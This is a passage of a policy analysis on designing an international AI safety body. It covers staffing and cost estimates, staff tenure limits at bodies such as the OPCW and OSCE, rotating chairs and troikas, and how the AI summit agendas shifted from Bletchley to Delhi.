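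Overlapping membership best explains why GPAI merged with the OECD. Of the 28 countries in GPAI before the merger, 22 belonged to the OECD. The OECD had adopted principles on AI in 2019 and opened an AI policy observatory in early 2020, months before GPAI began. China belonged to neither, so GPAI lacked the global reach that would have set it apart. The overlap made a merger easy and a separate body hard to justify. This is a judgement about one case, and there is no way to test whether more staff or Chinese membership would have changed the outcome.

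GPAI also shows why the outcomes have to be kept separate. It survived, at least in name, and gained members. The merger doesn't count as drift, because the members adopted it openly. Whether GPAI stays faithful to its founding purpose depends on whether experts still get money and time for practical projects or spend most of their effort on OECD policy papers. The largest departure from the original idea came before the secretariat existed, when governments gave up on an independent scientific panel.

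The founders of an AI safety body should check what its likely members already fund elsewhere. The UN's scientific panel, the *International AI Safety Report* and the network of national institutes already do much of the work of linking science and policy. A new office that only convenes the same governments and summarises the same research could end up the way GPAI did, even if its staff worked well. Verification overlaps much less with the work of existing bodies, but it needs many more people.

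### How many people an AI body would need

A rough estimate shows how much more. It assumes a body with 50 member governments and staff who each work 200 eight-hour days a year after holidays, illness and training. The workloads are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

| Task | Assumption | Staff-days a year | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Convening** | | | |
| Two meetings of the governing body | 200 staff-days each | 400 | 2 |
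| Ten expert meetings | 40 staff-days each | 400 | 2 |
| Records, website and letters to members | Two full-time posts | 400 | 2 |
| Finance, legal and personnel work | Two full-time posts | 400 | 2 |
| Executive head and deputy | Two full-time posts | 400 | 2 |
| **Writing assessments** | | | |
| One main report by 100 volunteer authors | One coordinator for every 20 authors | 1,000 | 5 |
| Four short updates | 100 staff-days each | 400 | 2 |
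| 5,000 review comments | 20 minutes each | About 200 | 1 |
| **Verifying** | | | |
| 40 model tests (ten developers, four models each) | Four specialists for 30 days | 4,800 | 24 |
| 400 site visits (100 data centres, four visits each) | Three inspectors for ten days, including travel and the report | 12,000 | 60 |
| 400 declarations from data centres | Two days to check each one | 800 | 4 |
| One emergency desk, staffed day and night | 8,760 hours | About 1,100 | 6 |
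| Security, computing, legal and management support | One person for every two technical staff | 9,400 | 47 |

A body that only convenes would need 10 people, the same number as the Antarctic office. One that also writes assessments with volunteer authors would need 18, close to the climate panel's 17. That match is slightly weaker support for the estimate than it looks, because the climate panel has far more authors and relies on technical units outside its secretariat. If 100 volunteer authors would each have given 20 days, replacing them with paid staff would take ten more people, for a total of 28. Adding verification to the 18-person version would bring the total to 159.

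The climate panel budgets about CHF 180,000 for each post it funds, which excludes two senior officials and a junior one whose salaries others cover. The FSB's recorded costs come to about CHF 400,000 per person, including travel and some unusually large tax reimbursements. At those rates, the convening body would cost roughly CHF 1.8 million to 4 million a year, the assessment body CHF 3.2 million to 7.2 million, and the verifying body CHF 29 million to 64 million. Secure buildings and the computing power to test frontier models would be extra, and the computing could be expensive.

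The total depends heavily on how verification works. If inspectors visit each data centre once a year and cameras or other sensors are used for the rest of the monitoring, the total falls to about 92 people, though somebody would have to build and maintain the sensors. With two resident inspectors at every site, as at American nuclear plants, it rises to about 370. The number of member governments matters much less, since doubling the convening staff would add only ten people.

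The cheapest way to verify is to let national institutes run the tests and visits while the international office repeats one in ten. The office would then need about 46 people, including the emergency desk and the staff who check declarations. That is probably as small as the secretariat can be if the body has to verify anything. The institutes would still need roughly 80 specialists and inspectors between them, and governments would have to let outsiders repeat tests of their companies.

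## What do limits on length of service do?

Even the smallest office that can verify anything, at about 46 people, depends on the quality of its staff, so founders also have to decide how long to keep them. Non-career organisations make even their best professionals leave after a set number of years. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that countries comply with the global ban, adopted a seven-year limit in 1999, and its members have been adding exceptions for most of the time since.

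### What supporters expect

Officials' knowledge of how laboratories work goes out of date after they leave one, and a limit on length of service obliges the organisation to keep hiring people who have just come from one. The director-general of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) wanted to loosen that agency's seven-year limit, but IRENA's *Staff Tenure Policy* (2021) also lists arguments for keeping it. It says that turnover brings in new ideas and gives the agency more chances to hire women and people from underrepresented countries, and that long-serving staff may resist change or come to feel that they have earned special treatment. These arguments concern support staff, but they apply at least as well to professionals.

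Governments care a lot about access to posts. Suppose 50 of them share an office of 15 people, and each wants one of its citizens to have a turn. Fifty vacancies would take about 23 years to come up if everyone serves seven years, and about 67 years if everyone serves twenty.

A limit also stops anyone from becoming indispensable. After two decades, an official may be the only person who remembers why members adopted a rule, and delegates who arrived last year will find it hard to argue with her. If the staff are all fairly new, delegates can argue with them on more equal terms.

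Supporters also think a limit makes staff less tempted to enlarge the organisation. Liu thinks staff want security and promotion, and in a career organisation both are easier to get if the organisation grows. A manager who must leave in four years has less to gain from a new division that will take five years to build.

Some governments have a more basic objection to lifelong posts. In *Is This Any Way to Run an Organization?*, Shkolnikov looked at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which works on conflict prevention, elections and human rights. He thought some members defended its limits on length of service because they distrusted career bodies such as the UN, or expected that the OSCE would one day no longer be needed. Planning for that possibility makes practical sense for a new institution. If all staff have to leave within seven years, governments can close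 the office by ending recruitment and waiting. With lifelong contracts, they would have to pay people to leave.

### What critics say it costs

Shkolnikov wrote around 2009, after 13 years with the OSCE. He could stay that long because his time on loan from a government before 1999 didn't count towards its limit on length of service. His evidence is mostly his own experience, but he explains how a limit affects daily work in more detail than the official documents do.

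His main complaint is the loss of institutional memory. Files usually record what a project did, but seldom why it failed or which partners proved unreliable. The people who know have left, and they had no incentive to write it down. Their successors may repeat the failed project with ministry officials who remember the last attempt. Governments that dislike the organisation's work can also wait for its staff to leave, as they can with the OSCE's rotating chairs. An election adviser limited to five or seven years might see only one electoral cycle in a country.

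Staff also think about their next employer. Shkolnikov found that everyone without a government job to return to eventually put their job search ahead of their work. Managers knew this, and rewarded experienced staff near the end of their service by giving some of those people's tasks to less experienced colleagues, even when quality suffered. At an AI safety body, an inspector's next employer could be a company they are now inspecting.

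Shkolnikov saw limits on length of service protect poor performers, although supporters say that limits clear them out. Managers had little reason to act against a weak colleague who would leave anyway, and members tolerated bad appointments for the same reason. He describes the head of one OSCE entity who surrounded himself with advisers from his own country, then offered a deputy's post to the spouse of one of them without a competition. A career organisation can have the same problem, and without a limit a bad appointee might stay for thirty years.

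Limits on service also increase the number of former employees who may know a body's secrets, a drawback Shkolnikov doesn't discuss. Over twenty years, an office of 500 with a seven-year limit produces about 1,430 former employees, most of whom will have needed another job. If people stayed for twenty years on average, it would produce 500. OPCW staff must protect confidential information even after they leave, but the organisation has much less power over them by then.

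### The chemical weapons inspectors

In July 1999 the OPCW's members adopted Staff Regulation 4.4, and a later edition of the regulations keeps its main terms (OPCW 2018). Nobody gets a permanent contract. The first contract normally lasts up to three years, extensions become "progressively more difficult" to obtain, and total service is limited to seven years. The Director-General may exempt locally recruited support staff and linguists. The most senior officials get three years and up to four one-year extensions, also a maximum of seven years. The OPCW follows Drummond's rule that staff must not take instructions from governments, but it does not offer them a permanent career.

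The OPCW's members left its Executive Council to decide when to start counting the seven years. Because the organisation had opened in 1997, many staff would have reached the limit at about the same time. The OPCW (2003) spread out the departures so that, from 2003, an average of one-seventh of the staff covered by the limit would leave each year. The Director-General could keep some people longer to protect the organisation's finances and operations. By January 2009, no more than 10 percent of the covered staff who had been in post in July 1999 could remain. Everyone over the limit had to leave by the end of 2009.

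Members amended this timetable in 2006 and again in 2011. The OPCW (2011) let the Director-General keep granting extensions until April 2016, but only for work on verifying and inspecting the destruction of weapons, and up to a limit of ten years' total service. Members called this a one-time measure that set no precedent.

Three years later they made another exception, which allowed the Director-General to rehire former inspectors from 2014 if no other qualified candidates with relevant experience were available. According to IRENA's summary of that decision, inspectors had to spend a full year away before they could return for up to three years, and returning inspectors could fill no more than a fifth of the inspectors' posts. Members renewed the arrangement in 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024, and in 2024 they still described it as exceptional and interim.

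The departures of 2023 help to explain why they kept it. In OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024), members noted that 35 inspectors had reached their limit that year, including 21 who had led inspection teams. The timing was bad because junior inspectors had had fewer chances to gain experience during and after the pandemic. Replacements also take time to train. The OPCW (2023) reported that an intake of 13 new inspectors had to complete courses and certifications, including one on working safely around chemical warfare agents. Replacing the 35 inspectors would take almost three intakes of that size, and replacing the team leaders would take longer.

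Routine inspections continued. According to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 106th Session* (2024), the organisation completed 82 inspections of the chemical industry between March and July 2024, towards a target of 200 for the year. However, the number of inspections is a poor guide to their quality, because an inexperienced team may visit as many factories as a good one and notice less. The Director-General still asked members for more flexibility on rehiring, so that the organisation would be ready for unusual missions such as investigating an alleged chemical attack.

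In November 2023 OPCW members extended the exceptions to staff who were not inspectors. They allowed up to three one-year extensions beyond the limit, for at most ten posts at a time, and required a review after three years (OPCW, 2023). Members acknowledged that the limit might make it harder for the secretariat to carry out its mandate. Gordon and Ward Neiman (2023), the ambassadors who led the negotiations, wrote in *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* that the vast majority of delegations supported modest changes.

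Those delegations could not agree on whether to let former staff return. Opponents feared that this would further disadvantage regions already underrepresented in the secretariat, while Gordon (2024), in *New Zealand Statement*, argued that targeted rehiring could improve geographic and gender balance. Either could be right, depending on where the former staff come from. If most come from well-represented countries, most of those rehired will too, unless the Director-General deliberately chooses people from other countries.

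Mexico and New Zealand tried again in 2024. Moreno Toscano's *Statement by the Permanent Representative of Mexico to the OPCW* describes a proposal that covered up to six of 470 posts, and puts this at less than 1 percent (it is about 1.3 percent). In March 2025, the OPCW approved a higher ceiling of 20 posts (OPCW, 2025). Former employees may now compete for one of these posts, normally after at least three years away, and serve another seven years, but nobody may do this more than once. Together with the ten extensions, this allows exceptions in up to 30 posts, or 6 percent of the total, in addition to the returning inspectors. A few people could now spend 14 years at the OPCW, which still calls itself a non-career organisation.

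The limit isn't the only reason the OPCW has had trouble keeping staff. In 2024 its Director-General said the organisation struggled to recruit and retain staff for many key posts, including directors, because it was not part of the UN's pension fund. CBW Events' report on the OPCW's 2023 review conference noted that delegates called for staff training but did not explore the cost of recruiting and training people the organisation cannot keep.

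The rule on rehiring inspectors was due for review at the annual conference that opened on 23 November 2026. That day, Director-General Sabrina Dallafior reported that members had not paid about €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget, and that she had asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). If inspections fall in 2027, the cause may be this shortfall rather than the service limit.

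### How other bodies apply a limit

The OPCW's rule is fairly strict compared with those of similar bodies. The table draws on a comparison IRENA gave its members in 2021, updated with the OPCW's later changes. The CTBTO is the organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban.

| Body | Usual limit for professional staff | Senior posts | Ways to stay longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Seven years | Three years, then up to four one-year extensions | A few extensions of up to three years; a few second terms; inspectors may return for three years |
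| OSCE | Seven years in one post, ten in total | Five years for many managers; four for directors and heads of mission | Move to another post, within the ten-year total |
| IRENA | Normally seven years | Deputy head: up to four years, renewable once | Two more years; up to four further years for staff in post in January 2017 |
| CTBTO | Seven years | Same | Exceptions for essential expertise or memory; return after more than a year away |
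| IAEA | Normally five years | Deputy heads: normally up to five years, renewable | Up to two more years; long-term contracts, renewable until retirement, for essential functions |
| OECD | Five years on fixed-term contracts | No limit at the two top grades | Up to three more years; an open-ended contract after a review |

The OSCE lets staff serve up to seven years in one post but ten in total, which gives them a reason to change posts and spreads experience across the organization. It also gives someone in her seventh year a reason to want a new post created. The OSCE seems to have anticipated this, because regrading a post does not give its holder more time if the work is much the same. Shorter limits for managers keep them from becoming entrenched, but they also mean that the people in charge of the most difficult work leave first. Two successive directors could both be gone within eight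 years, while an officer who changed posts once could stay for ten.

IRENA's director-general warned about the consequences of the agency's limit soon after it began to take effect. The agency had opened a decade earlier, and many of its early recruits would reach the limit at about the same time, with the first departures in 2024 and the peak between 2026 and 2030. He calculated that under the existing rules all 151 employees would have to leave within ten years, and that "all institutional memory" would go with them. Any seven-year limit replaces everyone within seven years, so the more serious problem was that many people would leave at about the same time, with few experienced colleagues left to teach the newcomers.

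He proposed letting support staff stay until they were 65, and moving some professionals to open-ended contracts after five years. The financial case for this was weak. IRENA projected a net saving of $1.9 million over ten years, less than 1 percent of the $232 million total. Professional staff would cost $182.2 million instead of $186.5 million, but support staff would cost $2.3 million more.

The same paper cites a consultancy's estimate that replacing an employee can cost as much as 150 percent of the annual salary. If that were typical, turnover would cost an office of 500 that replaced a seventh of its staff every year the equivalent of 107 salaries, or about a fifth of its payroll. This higher estimate includes lost productivity, while IRENA counted salaries and the expense of moving people in and out. The true cost probably lies between the two figures and depends mostly on how long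 newcomers take to become good at the job.

### How much experience a limit leaves

If an office hires the same number of people every year and everyone stays for exactly seven years, one-seventh of the staff leave each year. The staff's experience is spread evenly between zero and seven years, so the average is three and a half years.

In practice, people leave sooner, because some find better jobs and some don't get a second contract. Suppose half of the newcomers leave after three years and half stay for seven. The average stay is then five years, so an office of 500 has to hire 100 people a year. The 50 recruits a year who leave after three years make up 150 of the staff at any time, and their average experience is 1.5 years. The 50 who stay for seven make up the other 350, with an average of 3.5 years. The average across the whole office is 2.9 years.

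| How long people stay | Share leaving each year | Average experience | Leavers a year, office of 15 | Leavers a year, office of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4 years | 25% | 2 years | 3.8 | 125 |
| Half for 3 years, half for 7 | 20% | 2.9 years | 3 | 100 |
| Exactly 7 years | 14% | 3.5 years | 2.1 | 71 |
| Exactly 20 years | 5% | 10 years | 0.8 | 25 |

The same percentages do more damage in a small office. An office of 500 may have eight lawyers and lose one in a typical year, whereas an office of 15 probably has only one and loses her knowledge completely when she leaves. Chance also causes larger swings in a small office's turnover. If everyone served seven years but their leaving dates fell at random, the office of 15 would lose four or more people, over a quarter of its staff, in about one year out of six. The office of 500 would almost never lose such a large share in one year.

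People also tend to do less work when they have just arrived and when they are looking for their next job. If everyone did half their normal work in their first and last years, the office would lose one full year of work per stay. With everyone staying for a seven-year limit, this would be equivalent to losing about two people from an office of 15 and 71 from an office of 500. If everyone left after four years, the loss would rise to almost four people and 125. These figures are probably too high, because many people start quickly and work hard until their last day, but they show why early departures matter as much as the limit itself. If a body with a seven-year limit pays poorly, its staff may in practice stay only four years.

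All this assumes that the office already has a mixture of new and experienced people, which a new body doesn't have. If an AI safety agency hired its whole staff in 2028 and gave everyone seven years, they would all leave in 2035. The founders could hire in stages, or give the first recruits different lengths of service, to avoid the problem that the OPCW had to fix in 2003.

### Whether a limit prevents mission drift

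The OPCW and IRENA documents are almost entirely about staff competence, not mission drift. Neither those documents nor Shkolnikov's article compares how far limited-service and career organisations have moved from their founding purposes. They contain some evidence that bodies change direction under a service limit.

The OSCE is the clearest case. Its missions began by monitoring tense places and reporting what they saw. According to Shkolnikov, they later moved into running projects, such as reviewing draft laws and helping with civil registers and justice reform, often at the expense of monitoring. He attributes part of this shift to competition, because short training courses looked trivial beside the work of NGOs and national aid agencies. Member governments also voted money for projects. The limit on length of service, in force since 1999, didn't remove either pressure. A newcomer who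 wants something impressive to show the next employer may also be keener on projects than someone who expects to stay.

IRENA's director-general took over in 2019 and promised to broaden the agency's work. In a 2021 paper, he proposed expanding into areas that included project facilitation and the geopolitics of energy. He also asked members to loosen the limit on length of service, partly so that the agency would have the staff for its new work. He had set out to broaden the agency's work while the limit was still in force, although a supporter of limits could point out that he later linked a larger agenda to longer careers.

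The OPCW, which carries out chemical weapons inspections, provides a direct test of the idea that staff who cannot stay won't try to enlarge their employer. *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi, 2017) describes a debate about whether the OPCW should shrink once countries had destroyed their declared stockpiles, which some governments saw as a chance to pay less. The secretariat had already published a paper in 2015 on the organisation's role in 2025, which suggested that it needed money for new priorities in verification, training and engagement. The secretariat made these plans even though most of its professional staff would have to leave before 2025 and so had little personal interest in the organisation's size by then.

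Their planning wasn't necessarily drift, because the treaty covers preventing new chemical weapons and assisting members as well as destroying old weapons. The OPCW's language also changed. Its documents rarely used the word "non-proliferation" in the early years, but used it regularly under the second Director-General, who took office after members removed the first in 2002. IDSA's *Preparing For The 4th Review Conference Of The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggests that such changes may reflect shifts in members' priorities. If so, the governments were changing direction, and limiting how long staff could serve would not have stopped them.

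Limits may even encourage staff to neglect difficult work. Shkolnikov thought that the OSCE had become less active in the countries that violated its principles most seriously, partly because new staff weren't comfortable working there and preferred places where other international organisations were already active. An AI inspectorate could have the same problem if each new group of inspectors concentrated on cooperative companies and left the difficult ones to their successors. The OSCE example comes from one former official, though, who also had other explanations for the organisation's decline.

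A limit on length of service probably weakens one motive for expansion, the wish to build a long career in a growing office. Other motives remain, including members' enthusiasms and competition with other organisations. To find out how much the career motive matters, founders could start with Liu's job postings and check whether organisations with service limits moved into fashionable subjects more slowly than career organisations with similar mandates and funders.

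### Seven years in a field that changes within months

Someone who joined a testing agency in December 2019, a month after OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, would now be leaving after seven years. Little of what she knew then about the strongest models would still be useful, so if she is good at her job today, it is because she kept learning after she joined.

A seven-year limit alone can't keep staff's technical knowledge current. In an office where everyone serves seven years, people left their previous jobs three and a half years ago on average. Cutting that average to six months would require everyone to leave after a year, and the office would spend most of its time recruiting. An AI body would need other ways to stay current, such as regular work with new models, paid time for study and short visits by outside researchers. With these in place, it would have less need to dismiss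 good people to make room for newer ones.

Other knowledge lasts much longer. An experienced inspector knows how to run an inspection when the hosts are unhelpful, and which explanations for missing records tend to be true. A lawyer may remember what members meant by a vague phrase in the treaty. Seven years is rather short for this kind of work, especially if people need three or four of them before they can lead a team. Van Ham and colleagues thought that the constant loss of experts under the OPCW's limit made it harder to follow rapid changes in chemistry, though they added that few people were complaining about it at the time. The OPCW's secretariat funded their study with EU money.

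A single limit for everyone therefore suits an AI safety body poorly. The IAEA, which Støre mentioned as a model for AI, has a more suitable system. Most of its professionals can expect to stay five years, perhaps seven, but it can keep some until retirement where it needs continuity. An AI body could likewise keep a minority of its staff until retirement, such as senior inspectors and the people who maintain its records and legal history. A 2005 colloquium on the OSCE's future went further and proposed fixed-term contracts with rigorous performance reviews and no maximum length of service. This would keep good people but rely on managers to dismiss the others.

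Exceptions are meant to preserve expertise, but they could also make experts more timid. At the OPCW, the Director-General decides who gets an extension, so an employee in her sixth year who hopes for one has a good reason not to contradict the Director-General. At the CTBTO, a panel compares the employee with outside candidates before the head decides. An AI body could do the same and also publish the number of exceptions and the reasons for each. It should decide which posts qualify before anyone holds them, since it is much harder to judge whether a job needs continuity when a well-liked colleague is about to lose it.

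## Does rotating leadership keep a body on course?

Limits on service stop staff from settling in, and rotation does the same for governments in the chair, usually by replacing them after a year. Supporters hope that governments taking turns will keep one another loyal to the founding purpose, and they add a troika so that each government watches another do the job before taking the chair. Troikas pass on work fairly reliably, but the records of the G20, the OSCE, the European Union and the AI summits give much less reason to think that they preserve the founding purpose.

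### How a troika passes the chair along

Suppose six governments, A to F, take turns chairing an AI testing agency for a year each. While B is chair, the troika consists of B, the previous chair A and the next chair C. At the end of the year, A leaves, C becomes chair and D joins.

| Year | Previous chair | Current chair | Next chair | Members left from the first troika |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | 3 |
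| 2 | B | C | D | 2 |
| 3 | C | D | E | 1 |
| 4 | D | E | F | 0 |

Two of the troika's three members stay on after each change, but after three changes all the original members have gone. Even an OPCW inspector, who normally has to leave after seven years, will see the whole troika replaced twice.

The overlap helps the next chair take over files, contacts and unfinished business. For example, B might persuade a developer to let the agency test its next model, which then comes out after B's year as chair has ended. B is still in the troika, knows whom to phone, and can tell C what it promised the developer in return. D also hears about the deal, a year before taking the chair.

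A shared purpose is harder to hand over, as a simple example shows. Suppose six governments, A to F, chair the body in turn and want testing to take up 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0 percent of the agenda respectively, with the rest going to training courses and trade promotion. If each chair got its way, testing would fall from 80 percent under B to 20 percent under E. Now suppose the troika of previous, current and next chairs averages its members' wishes. A, B and C average 80 percent, B, C and D average 60, and so on down to 20 for D, E and F. The troika makes no difference in any of these years, because each chair's preference is midway between those of its predecessor and successor.

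A troika helps when one odd chair comes between steady ones. If everybody wants 100 percent except C, who wants 10, single chairs would produce 100 under B, 10 under C and 100 under D. The averaging troika would produce 70 in all three years. No year falls to 10, but C's influence begins before its term and continues after it, and testing loses 90 points in total either way. In real troikas the current chair usually has the most weight, which brings the results closer to those of single chairs. Founders can therefore expect a troika to soften a single bad year, but not to stop a steady decline.

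### How a chair steers an agenda

How much rotating the leadership matters depends on how much power a chair has. In *The Power of the Chair* (2010), the political scientist Jonas Tallberg argues that governments accept a chair because large negotiations easily get stuck without someone to manage the agenda, broker agreements and speak for the group to outsiders. He examined the EU, world trade talks and UN environmental conferences, and found that the tools a chair needs for these jobs also let it favour its own interests.

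One of the chair's tools is information. Delegations exaggerate their demands in public because others will hold them to any minimum they admit, but they often tell the chair in confidence what they could accept. The chair therefore has the best idea of which deals are possible, and if several would work, it can propose the one it likes best. The chair also controls much of the procedure, including when to meet, what to discuss first, whose draft to work from and when to announce that everyone agrees.

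The country chairing the testing agency might be home to a large AI developer that dislikes surprise inspections. It could delay them without arguing against them, by scheduling the subject for the last hour of the last day, after an easy item on training that overruns, and then referring it to a working group that will report next year. Nobody would have voted against inspections, and the chair's summary could truthfully say that talks are continuing.

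In a 2003 article on the EU presidency, Tallberg distinguished three ways of shaping an agenda: adding a subject, changing the emphasis among existing subjects, and keeping a subject off the agenda. Finland added a subject during its first EU presidency, in the second half of 1999, when it promoted a "Northern Dimension" of policy towards Russia and other northern neighbours. Germany, which had chaired in the first half of that year, used the position to postpone a decision on a directive that would make carmakers, including its own, pay for scrapping old cars. The EU adopted the directive in 2000, after Germany's term had ended.

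As the German case suggests, a chair's power has limits. The other members still have to agree to its proposals, and it will soon be an ordinary member under another chair. Rotation is also reasonably fair, because every member gets a turn at the advantages of chairing.

Rotating the chair is fair to members, but it doesn't protect the agenda, because each government can add its favourite subject to those of earlier chairs. Spain launched a partnership with Mediterranean countries when it held the EU presidency in 1995, so after Finland's turn the EU had both a southern project and a northern one.

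### The G20 and the OSCE

Finance ministers and central bank governors set up the G20 in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, and it has used a troika since 2002. National leaders first met as the G20 in Washington in November 2008, to deal with a much larger crisis. Their declaration had 16 numbered paragraphs and a plan for repairing financial regulation. The 2023 New Delhi declaration had 83 paragraphs. By then the G20 had taken up development, corruption, health, tourism, culture and many other subjects.

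Leaders adopted the new subjects openly and by consensus, so most of this growth isn't drift in the strict sense. But a troika was in place throughout, and it may have helped the additions to last, because a host that has worked alongside its predecessor for a year will find it awkward to abolish the predecessor's favourite project. For example, India started a working group on disaster risk in 2023, and the next two chairs, Brazil and South Africa, kept it going.

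When the United States took over as chair in December 2025, it promised to cut the G20's agenda back to basics, covering growth, deregulation, energy and new technology. It also said it would not invite South Africa, which belonged in the troika as the previous chair. Anyone who preferred the original financial forum might welcome the shorter agenda, but one government chose it alone. The exclusion of South Africa shows that a troika works only while its members are willing to cooperate.

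Since 1992 the OSCE has had a similar arrangement, in which one country's foreign minister chairs for a calendar year with help from the previous and next chairs. All 57 participating states must agree on each chair, so any of them can block a candidate. Russia blocked Estonia's bid to chair in 2024. As a result, North Macedonia chaired for almost all of 2023 with no successor preparing to take over, and only two of the three ministers were in place.

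States settled on Malta, which is not a member of NATO, as chair at the end of November 2023, about a month before its term began. A new chair normally has at least a year to learn the job. At the same ministerial meeting, in Skopje, states extended the terms of the OSCE's four most senior officials by only nine months. The extensions ran out in September 2024, and other staff filled in until ministers agreed on replacements in December. Finland, which states had chosen well before the dispute, took the chair in 2025 as planned, and Switzerland followed in 2026.

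The rotation recovered, with some damage. But even a complete troika could not protect the OSCE's monitoring in Ukraine, one of its most important tasks. The monitors had been there since 2014, under a mandate that states had to renew by consensus. In March 2022, a month after launching its full-scale invasion, Russia refused to renew it. Sweden, Poland and North Macedonia made up the troika, and all three wanted the monitors to stay. In earlier years, the OSCE had also moved from monitoring towards running projects, as Shkolnikov described, while it had troikas and limits on how long its staff could serve.

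### The European Union's lasting president

Until 2009, the government that held the EU's six-month presidency also chaired the European Council, where national leaders set the Union's direction. Leaders of large countries had to work with a new chair twice a year, and each chair had a favourite project and a national government to run. The Lisbon Treaty, which took effect on 1 December 2009, gave the European Council a dedicated president. Leaders elect the president for a term of two and a half years, renewable once, and the president may not hold national office.

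Herman Van Rompuy, Donald Tusk and Charles Michel each served both terms, so each stayed in office through about ten changes of the rotating presidency. António Costa took over in December 2024.

The presidency still rotates one level down, in most of the meetings where ministers negotiate laws. With 27 members and six-month terms, each country's turn comes every thirteen and a half years. Three successive presidencies, called a trio, agree on a programme for their combined 18 months. People sometimes confuse a trio with a troika, which replaces one member at a time. A trio replaces all three at once, so governments A, B and C above would work together for 18 months and then hand everything to D, E and F. A trio is better at sharing a plan, but continuity at the end of each plan depends on the permanent staff and the lasting president.

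The new post made it easier to disown a rotating chair that acted on its own. Hungary took over the presidency on 1 July 2024, and within days Prime Minister Viktor Orbán began a self-declared peace mission that included a visit to Moscow. Michel said publicly that the rotating presidency had no mandate to deal with Russia for the EU. Under the old rules, Orbán himself would have chaired the European Council.

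It is much harder to tell whether the change has kept the EU closer to its purposes, because the same treaty also altered voting rules, the powers of the European Parliament and the conduct of foreign policy. Within months, the euro crisis had taken over the leaders' agenda, followed by migration, Brexit, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, all of which would have demanded their attention under any president.

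Founders of an AI body can at least copy this division of labour. A long-term chair could run the meetings on testing and inspection, while governments take turns chairing the rest.

### The AI summits, from Bletchley to 2028

The AI summits are the closest test for an AI safety body because they began with a clear focus on the safety of advanced AI and have changed hosts every time. The series has six known hosts, from Britain to the United Arab Emirates, the same number as in the example (A to F).

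| Summit | Host and partner | Who took part | Agenda | Commitments on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 invited participants | Safety of advanced AI | A declaration on risks; a smaller group's statement on testing; a scientific report |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK | The same 28 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Companies promise safety frameworks; governments plan to propose risk thresholds |
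| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | France, with India | More than 100 countries | Public interest AI, work, innovation, trust, global governance | No agreed thresholds |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | India | More than 100 countries | Adoption and inclusive growth | Companies promise data on how people use AI, and tests in more languages |
| Geneva AI Summit, June 2027 | Switzerland, with the UAE | Mainly ministers | Prosperity, and trustworthy and safe use | Still open |
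| 2028 summit | United Arab Emirates | – | Not yet set | – |

The summits grew as their titles changed from "safety" to "action" to "impact". About 100 people attended at Bletchley and more than 1,000 in Paris, according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), while India recorded 600,000 participants.

The Seoul summit stayed fairly close to the original purpose. Its hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, but the meeting produced the strongest promises of the series. Companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI agreed to write safety frameworks, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of Britain's approach to AI regulation. They promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. China's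 government did not sign the Seoul Declaration, though it had signed the declaration at Bletchley and would sign the one in Paris.

At Seoul, governments also said that they would work out at what point the risks of an advanced model become severe, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) called this a key next step for the series, and the summits a natural place to take it. A troika exists to carry this kind of unfinished work from one host to the next.

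The Paris declaration contained no such thresholds. France had organised the summit around five workstreams, and safety was one part of the workstream on trust, as Velasco noted beforehand. Sixty-one countries signed the declaration, according to Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Britain, which had started the summit series, complained that the text did too little on national security and on how global governance would work in practice.

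The Delhi summit went further in the same direction. Its declaration left out frontier AI altogether, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Companies agreed to publish anonymised information about how people use their models and to improve testing in different languages and settings. Both are useful, but neither would stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. The same analysis found that several companies had still not published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. No one was responsible for following up with them. Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* points out that the series has no system for tracking promises from one summit to the next.

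For the Geneva summit, the Swiss government has given equal prominence to AI as a driver of prosperity and to its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", in the words of the Swiss Federal Office of Communications. Safety is therefore among the main aims again, though only as part of one of them. SceneNow's *UAE to Co-Chair 2027 AI Summit With Switzerland & Host 2028 Edition* lists the Emirates' priorities as cooperation across borders, safe and inclusive use, help for developing countries and work on international governance. These priorities are broad enough to allow almost any agenda.

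### Would a troika have held the summits to safety?

People who want a formal troika can point to the lost thresholds. Under a troika, South Korea would have sat in on the French preparations and could have kept asking where the proposals were. The size of the agenda changes also fits their argument. The agenda widened only a little in Seoul, where Britain co-hosted. It changed most in Paris, where neither of the Seoul hosts co-chaired.

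The next handover suggests the opposite. India co-chaired the Paris summit, then hosted the next one in Delhi and continued in the direction France had set. So if overlap between hosts had any effect, it preserved the latest host's approach. The G20's troika seems to have worked the same way.

The AI summits had more continuity between hosts than the term "ad hoc" suggests. In June 2025, the Swiss ministries responsible for communications (UVEK) and foreign affairs (EDA) told their government that an informal process had emerged, with "a kind of troika" (*eine Art Troika*) of the previous, current and next hosts. *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (UVEK and EDA, 2026) collects the ministries' papers. Swiss officials had been in close contact with the Indian organisers since December 2024, and Switzerland co-chaired one of the working groups for the Delhi summit.

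It is less clear how much the sitting host decides. By December 2025, UVEK and EDA were writing that India would choose the location of the 2027 summit, but the Indian official who spoke to Hindustan Times played down the host's role. Both sides may have been describing the same lobbying from their own positions.

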